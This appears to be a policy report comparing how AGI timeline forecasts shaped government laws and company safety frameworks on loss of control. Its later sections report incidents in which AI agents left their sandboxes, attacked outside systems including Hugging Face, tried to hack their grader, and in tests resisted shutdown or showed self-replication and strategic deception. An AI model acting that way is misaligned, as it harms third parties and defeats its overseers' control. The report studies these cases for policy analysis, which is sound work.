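The order states that nothing in its process authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. It also covers only cyber ability, so a model that resisted shutdown but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. In practice the government may have gone further than the text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, developers face a requirement that appears in no law and that a president could drop at any time.

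That September, leaders of several AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day, he added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal mainly to competition with China and reports that his allies regarded the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

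Trump rejected international regulation of AI without arguing that advanced AI was far away. At the United Nations on 22 September he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In the same speech he proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and he signed an order to that effect a week later. The new name is poor evidence of a forecast, because it applies to ordinary software as much as to anything beyond human ability. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he rejects. That comparison suggests he doubted the danger itself, regardless of when he expected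 advanced AI to arrive.

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord includes protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). This provision is the most relevant to loss of control, because models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that summer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

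| Federal measure | Loss of control | What developers do | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Lists evasion of human control as a danger | Must report training plans and test results | Commerce Department |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommends research on control | No duty | Nobody |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Not covered | May offer early access to a model | NSA and other agencies |
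| Industry accord, September 2026 | Covers unintended access to systems | Promise audits and internal controls | Planned ten-person board |

Oversight has become somewhat firmer since the accord. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Trump's tone shifted too. In November, shortly after agreeing with Xi Jinping to work on joint guardrails, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", Thibodeau reports, though he had still not agreed to slow down.

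### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does more to address loss of control than any current federal measure. It requires large developers to produce safety frameworks and reports on internal use, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

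The definition of an incident includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under these conditions, SB 53 would probably not require a report if a model broke out of a test and into another company's computers without injuring anyone, deceiving its developer or causing damage on a catastrophic scale. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require the company to report within five days.

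New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul presented as building on California's framework, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. According to the trade publication The Paypers, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

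Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. California requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, which a regulator who only reads the company's reports might miss. But an audit of compliance will not show whether the framework itself is strong enough.

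The California and New York fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and the risk of lawsuits after an accident than on the fines.

Forecasts don't explain well why these states acted and the federal government did not. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois can read the same forecasts as members of Congress and hear from the same companies and researchers. Party control is a much clearer difference. Democrats governed all three states when they passed these laws, while Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. The parties were not completely divided, though, as the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation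 from a budget bill. Trump then signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

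Three later proposals would go much further than the June order. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues, who favor strong regulation, consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
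|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and limits on the pace of progress | Two Democrats and a Republican |

Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026. He is not formally on the revised version, although its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has said she is still talking to him. Like the Illinois law, her bill and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on outside organizations to examine developers. MONITOR would also bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, which no state requires.

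Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill deals with loss of control most directly. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to keep "meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast abilities grow or on the resources used to build new models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the main route to recursive self-improvement.

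The draft would also replace a fixed fine with liability for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties, which could cost developers much more. A company whose model broke into a hospital's network during a test might have to pay for the damage even if nobody was hurt. This would cover part of the gap in California's reporting duty.

Only this proposal directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, AGI has about a 16 percent chance of arriving within those 18 months with a median six years away, as the national security professionals forecast, and a 4 percent chance with a median 24 years away. If Congress took another year to pass the bill, the chance of AGI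 arriving before most of the measures took effect would rise to 25 and 7 percent. The sponsors may have good practical reasons for the delay, since the government would first have to hire evaluators and write standards.

### Deepfakes and companion chatbots

American lawmakers have adopted rules on AI content and products alongside rules on loss of control, which suggests that short AI timelines have not crowded out other concerns. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Federal law set no comparable deadline for frontier developers to report a model that escaped.

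The three states with frontier laws also regulate AI products:

- **California** passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must provide a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human.
- **New York** has similar rules on suicidal thoughts and on regular reminders that a companion is not human.
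- **Illinois** banned the use of AI to provide therapy in August 2025, while still allowing licensed therapists to use it for administrative work.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws two weeks apart, and his view of when AGI would arrive presumably did not change in that time. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal similarly introduced two bills a month apart. The first, in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to government tests for dangers such as loss of control. The second would ban AI companions for minors.

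Rules about products can also face less political opposition. Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law to override state AI rules, with an exception for child safety but none for loss of control. Legislatures can hear testimony from parents whose children were harmed by a chatbot, but not yet from victims of an AI catastrophe. This supports the idea that lawmakers act first on harm they can see, an explanation that fits early and late forecasts equally well.

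The First Amendment strictly limits the government's power to punish speech, so no American regulator could impose a pass mark for political answers like the one in China's chatbot standard. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. The federal government has more freedom to set rules for the AI it buys. Trump's July 2025 order against "ideological biases" in AI regulates content, but only in models that federal agencies buy. The First Amendment's limits would still apply if American forecasters expected AGI in 2080.

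### Why an early date can favor opposite policies

The earlier model of a rule's value left out competition between countries. Suppose that a safety rule has a chance r of costing the United States its lead, and that the official considers this a loss of size B. The value of the rule becomes

V = F(H) × (q × L × e − r × B),

where, as before, F(H) is the chance of arrival, q the chance of losing control, L the loss and e the share of the risk that the rule removes.

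The forecast multiplies both terms, so an earlier date makes both the rule's benefits and its drawbacks count for more. A change in the forecast cannot by itself turn an opponent into a supporter. Two officials might agree that L is 100, e is 10 percent, r is 5 percent and B is 20, while one puts q at 25 percent and the other at 1 percent.

| Official's view of control | Value with a median 24 years away | Value with a median 7 years away |
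|---|---|---|
| Difficult (q = 25%) | +0.38 | +0.95 |
| Easy (q = 1%) | −0.23 | −0.57 |

When both officials adopt the earlier date, the gap between them grows from 0.6 to 1.5. The first then has a stronger reason to support something like the SAFE AI Act, and the second has a stronger reason to race. A third official might expect AGI just as soon but think the rule would neither reduce the danger nor affect the race, so V would be zero for that official on any timeline.

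In the model, an early date leaves the other quantities unchanged, which may be wrong. Less time for safety research could raise q, and a close race could raise r, so the date might still change someone's mind in either direction. An official who expects AGI to arrive late may also oppose a rule because of its immediate cost to companies, which the formula omits.

Even so, it fits the administration's record better than the simple idea that expecting AGI sooner leads to stricter rules. In August 2025 the administration's advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, and in September 2026 the president spoke of something bigger than the industrial revolution. The administration opposed slowing down both times. Vice President JD Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*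 (Robles, 2026). The government's interest in testing and auditing models grew between those dates, but its June order justified the tests by what models could already do to computer networks, without any forecast of AGI.

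## Safety frameworks of AI companies

Comparing companies within one country is a better test of how forecasts affect safety rules than comparing China, the EU and the United States, which differ in much besides forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft answer to the same federal government and hire many of the same researchers, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. American politics is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for any differences between their safety policies.

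All five companies rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a safeguard when a model reaches a stated ability, whatever the date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to METR's work in 2023 and lists twelve companies that had published such a policy. No law required the early versions of these policies, so they are fairly direct evidence of what each company considered worth guarding against.

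### How one commitment works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a commitment on cyberattacks, which works in four steps:

1. OpenAI defines a level of ability. A model is rated "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself.
2. Staff test models during development and before release, and try to bring out the full extent of their abilities.
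3. A High rating triggers safeguards. OpenAI must protect the model against theft, and it must prevent misuse before releasing the model. Before using it on a large scale inside the company, it must also guard against the model acting against its developers' intentions.
4. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. The company's top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

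A higher rating, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches this rating, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability, after rating its earlier models no higher than High. It had published the first version of the framework in December 2023, well before any model came close to that level.

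OpenAI did not have to predict in 2023 when a model would become this good at hacking, and its commitment would still have applied if that had taken until 2035. People who disagree about timelines can therefore agree on an if-then commitment, as they can on the EU's computing threshold.

### How forecasts still matter

Companies have to choose which abilities to watch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and that ability is easier to assess. Its choice therefore depends partly on which abilities it expects AI to develop first.

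At OpenAI, ease of testing seems to have mattered more than expected timelines. The company fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that staff can measure the relevant ability. In April 2025 it moved self-replication and resistance to shutdown, one form of loss of control, to a lower-status list of subjects for further research because its account of how they would cause harm was not mature enough. It did this even though it predicted in the same document that its systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

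How often a company should test its models also depends on how fast it expects AI to progress. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If progress doubles in speed, six months brings as much change as a year did before. Anthropic partly allowed for this by also requiring tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold.

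Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every d months and that the safeguard takes L months to build. The company must start work when the measure reaches a fraction

2^(−L/d)

of the dangerous level. For a safeguard that takes a year, the fraction is one quarter if ability doubles every six months and one sixteenth if it doubles every three. The calculation needs a forecast of the pace just before the danger arrives, but not of the year. OpenAI uses this reasoning for AI self-improvement. Its High threshold, at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer, is partly a deadline for making progress on the larger investments it will need at Critical.

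Anthropic also sets calendar dates for some of its safety work. In February 2026, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build a better way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company finished in October, almost three months early.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research explicitly depends on a forecast. The company meets it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it begins to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automated research and with further acceleration likely.

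Doubling the pace of progress is a large change. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, one year brings two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. He also sees good reason to act on expectations, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

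This is the clearest case of a forecast triggering a company's safety rule, but outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR had unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

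Anthropic does not have to stop if a model meets the threshold. It plans to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for threats from people and from its own models, and attempt ambitious security research. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 does not cross it, so it is unclear whether the company's November announcement triggers the review requirement.

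OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach but has a stricter consequence, a halt in development. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the halt. That is right if "several months" means seven, which at five times the 2024 pace would give 35 months' worth of progress, but three months would give only 15. A research agent better than human scientists would also meet OpenAI's definition, and could trigger the halt sooner. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, which is harder to answer.

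### Five companies compared

The timelines in the table come from public statements by the companies' leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. They used different milestones and all have products to sell, so the table is not a reliable ranking of their timelines from earliest to latest.

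| Framework | Leader's stated timeline | Loss of control or self-improvement | Internal use or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Powerful AI possibly two years away (January 2026) | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research | Covers risky internal models, with an analysis due within 30 days |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away (February 2026) | Threshold for self-improvement; self-replication only under research | Covers large-scale internal use in some cases, and development at Critical |
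| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Even chance of AGI by 2030 (January 2026) | One risk area for misalignment and automated AI research | Covers internal deployments |
| Meta, version 2 | Superintelligence "now in sight" (July 2025) | Loss of control is one of three risk areas | The first version could already halt development |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months (February 2026) | Threshold for autonomy, including AI research | Tests during development as well as before release |

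All five leaders expect very advanced AI soon, and their companies all address loss of control or self-improvement in some form. The forecast explanation predicts this, but the table does not test that explanation because it includes no company whose leaders expect AGI late.

The companies are also better at identifying loss of control as a risk than at preparing for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found their safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research questions instead of measures they could apply. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Expecting advanced AI soon may persuade a company to adopt a threshold, but the company may still lack effective measures to apply when a model reaches it.

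Independent checks are weak too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version in two years, and the company has widened it each time. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the 2025 version expanded oversight of internal use. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

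### A research plan built on a date

In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which bases its research plan on a stated assumption about timelines. They consider many timelines plausible, including one in which AI matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls for safeguards that developers could put in place quickly at any point, because time may be short. It therefore favors methods that work with current ways of training AI, such as using AI to help people judge answers too difficult for them to check alone. In case training fails, it also proposes monitoring the model and restricting its access, as a company would with an employee it did not trust. The paper assumes that abilities will grow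 fairly smoothly, which would let researchers discover problems in each model before building a much stronger one.

If the researchers had been confident that AGI was forty years away, they could have put more effort into slower work, such as developing new kinds of AI that are easier to understand. The forecast thus affected which safety research they chose. It explains less about why they worried about control, because they gave separate reasons for that, such as the possibility that training would give a model the wrong goals. Google had also extended its safety framework to cover deceptive models two months before the paper appeared.

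### Meta's change of position

Of the five companies, Meta best fits the hypothesis that expected timelines shape safety rules. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, was the best-known skeptic of short timelines at any large AI company. In a March 2024 interview, he said that AGI would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

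LeCun also dismissed the idea that AI threatened human survival, so his confidence that people could control AI could explain the omission just as well as his expected timeline. The omission may not reflect his views, since Zuckerberg ran Meta and had made AGI a company goal in January 2024, more than a year before the framework came out.

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks in the first version and opens with a promise to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Between the two versions, Zuckerberg declared superintelligence within sight and LeCun announced that he was leaving. Both events fit the explanation that Meta's AI forecasts shaped the change. But California also passed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks to address loss of control and would have given Meta good reason to add the subject even if Zuckerberg had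 expected AGI to be decades away.

New frameworks are now less useful as evidence of what companies believe, because companies have legal duties to meet. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document separate from its *Preparedness Framework* to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its own decisions, including those about practices that go beyond the law.

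Microsoft is a partial counterexample to Meta. It published its framework in the same month as Meta and included a threshold for autonomy, which covers AI that can do AI research. Later that month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He did not predict when AGI would arrive, but Microsoft evidently addressed the subject in its policy despite his impatience with talk of it.

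With only five companies, Meta's case could easily be a coincidence. If one company has a prominent skeptic and one leaves out loss of control, there is a one-in-five chance that they are the same company even if the two traits are unrelated. The companies also copy one another, so they count for fewer than five independent cases. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria and that its reports on abilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's example. Such a sample can show that a forecast sometimes accompanies a rule, or that a supposed general pattern has exceptions, but it can't be used to measure how strongly forecasts influence rules in general. Changes within one company over time are more informative, because its culture and business differ less from year to year than those of separate companies do from each other.

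### Shorter timelines and a weaker promise

Anthropic is such a case, and it runs against the simple hypothesis. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In January 2026, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* of the dangers of powerful AI, which he thought could be two years away, according to Semafor. His company dropped the promise the following month.

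Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As with federal rules, shorter timelines increase both the drawbacks and the benefits of a pause.

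Although weaker in some respects, the new policy adds regular risk reports and published safety goals, and it keeps a conditional promise to delay. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To apply this rule, Anthropic must forecast its rivals' progress, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met.

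By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons: AI research had accelerated since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about deception or misalignment from such weak models. In his view, extra time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Someone who accepts this could oppose a slowdown while AGI is distant and support one when it is close, without changing their mind about whether AI is hard to control.

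Anthropic's own slowdown has been small so far. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, the company promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He presents the 14-day wait as only a first step, and a longer one would put Anthropic at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same.

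### Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers also share a political system but have made very different commitments. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that closely resembles the Western ones. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which developers should add safeguards and limit who can use a model. A "red line" marks an unacceptable danger, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. The risks include models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or do AI research without control.

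The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and Western models and found that none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models reached the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, but none reached it for uncontrolled AI research. China's binding rules leave out this kind of testing, but the political system evidently does not prevent Chinese researchers from doing it. However, the framework is voluntary, and a research laboratory has less to lose from a red line than a company that depends on releasing models.

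Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to stop if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, and to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's list of twelve published policies, compiled after that deadline, includes no Chinese company, not even Zhipu, which has shown interest in recursive self-improvement.

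In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an industry pledge that calls for safety teams, testing and research on frontier risks but sets no level of ability at which a company must stop. DeepSeek, one of the signatories, has unpublished tests that reportedly cover self-replication and cyberattack ability. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a private threshold for loss of control, or what it would do if a model crossed one.

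## Whether forecasts, incidents or rules changed first

If forecasts drive safety rules, forecasts should change before the rules do, and the people who draft the rules should cite those forecasts. The table lists the main changes since 2022 in chronological order.

| Date | Forecasts | Incidents and demonstrations | Rules and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Researchers' median for human-level AI is 2060 | – | EU AI Act under negotiation |
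| November 2022 | – | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| March to May 2023 | Some leading scientists bring their dates forward | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Chinese draft rules for chatbots; extinction statement |
| October to November 2023 | Researchers' median is 2047 | – | Biden's executive order; first AI summit declaration |
| August to September 2024 | – | – | AI Act becomes law; China's first framework mentions loss of control |
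| May to September 2025 | Von der Leyen expects AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 | Models resist shutdown in tests | EU code; California's SB 53; China's second framework |
| January to June 2026 | Amodei thinks powerful AI may be one to two years away | – | Trump's order on voluntary testing; Chinese guidelines on agents |
| July to August 2026 | – | Models enter real outside systems during tests | Illinois audit law; EU gains enforcement powers |
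| September 2026 | Amodei warns of a far more dangerous swarm in 6 to 12 months | Companies disclose more incidents | China's third framework; US-China incident channel |
| October to early December 2026 | Anthropic expects AI progress at twice the normal pace | UK institute reports on a July incident | EU questions developers; Britain proposes a compact; SAFE AI Act draft |

The order of events alone proves little, because striking incidents are common enough that most rules will come soon after one. If incidents happen at random about twice a year, a rule adopted on an arbitrary date has a 63 percent chance (1 − e^(−2 × 0.5)) of falling within six months after one. Rules also take months or years to write, so drafters may have settled a clause long before publication. The reasons people gave at the time are therefore better evidence of what prompted a rule than the dates are.

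### From ChatGPT to the first summit

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, researchers began to expect human-level AI much sooner. Their median expected date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues expanded the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers, so the expansion probably did not cause the change.

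ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanations for the earlier median, though two surveys 14 months apart are not enough to tell when people changed their minds. Near-term forecasts changed less than the median suggests. The expected dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, as in the earlier model of a rule's value, moving the median from 37 years away to 24 raises the probability of it arriving within ten years from 17 to 25 percent. This makes the rule about one and a half times as valuable, which seems too small a change to explain how quickly governments took up the subject in 2023.

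Researchers' views on an intelligence explosion changed much less. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave a median answer of "even chance" when asked whether AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession 30 years after reaching human level rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

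Political action on AI moved faster than the surveys. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A week later the British government announced that it would host the first summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration.

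The 2047 median cannot have prompted the summit, which Britain announced four months before researchers answered the survey in October. Grace and colleagues published the results the following January. Neither the extinction statement nor the declaration gives a date for advanced AI, although the declaration refers to AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change".

Forecasts may still have mattered by influencing the people who issued the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the extinction statement, told The New York Times in early May that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. His forecast changed before he issued his public warnings, which fits the explanation that forecasts changed first, but he changed it after seeing what the new models could do.

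The wording of the EU's AI Act shows how such warnings could reach a legal text. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control", a phrase it attributes to "international approaches" and which also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. European negotiators were still working on the Act when the summit took place, so they very probably took the phrase from the declaration. An expected date for AGI may have motivated some of the scientists whose warnings preceded the summit, but the recital doesn't include one.

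In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that focused on content and did not mention loss of control. ChatGPT's release can therefore explain why both China and the EU wrote rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, but it cannot explain why only the EU's rules came to include loss of control.

### AI agents in real systems

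In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using internally got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, according to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and they tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

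Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

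In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain the lower rate.

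These findings are about control and contain no forecast of when AGI will arrive. An official who read them could reasonably decide that losing control is more likely without changing when they expect AGI. If that official then supported stricter rules, the forecast explanation would be wrong in that case.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's essays from 2026 come close to such a case, because his demands grew while his forecast changed little. In January he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, his forecast was similar, but he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency rules were no longer enough. He wanted binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. On 12 September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

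He based a new forecast on his two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the faster pace of AI research. He wrote that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Here an incident helped produce a forecast, and both supported the same proposal.

His plan has three steps:

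1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside the banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
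3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and work out how each side could verify that the other complies.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training.

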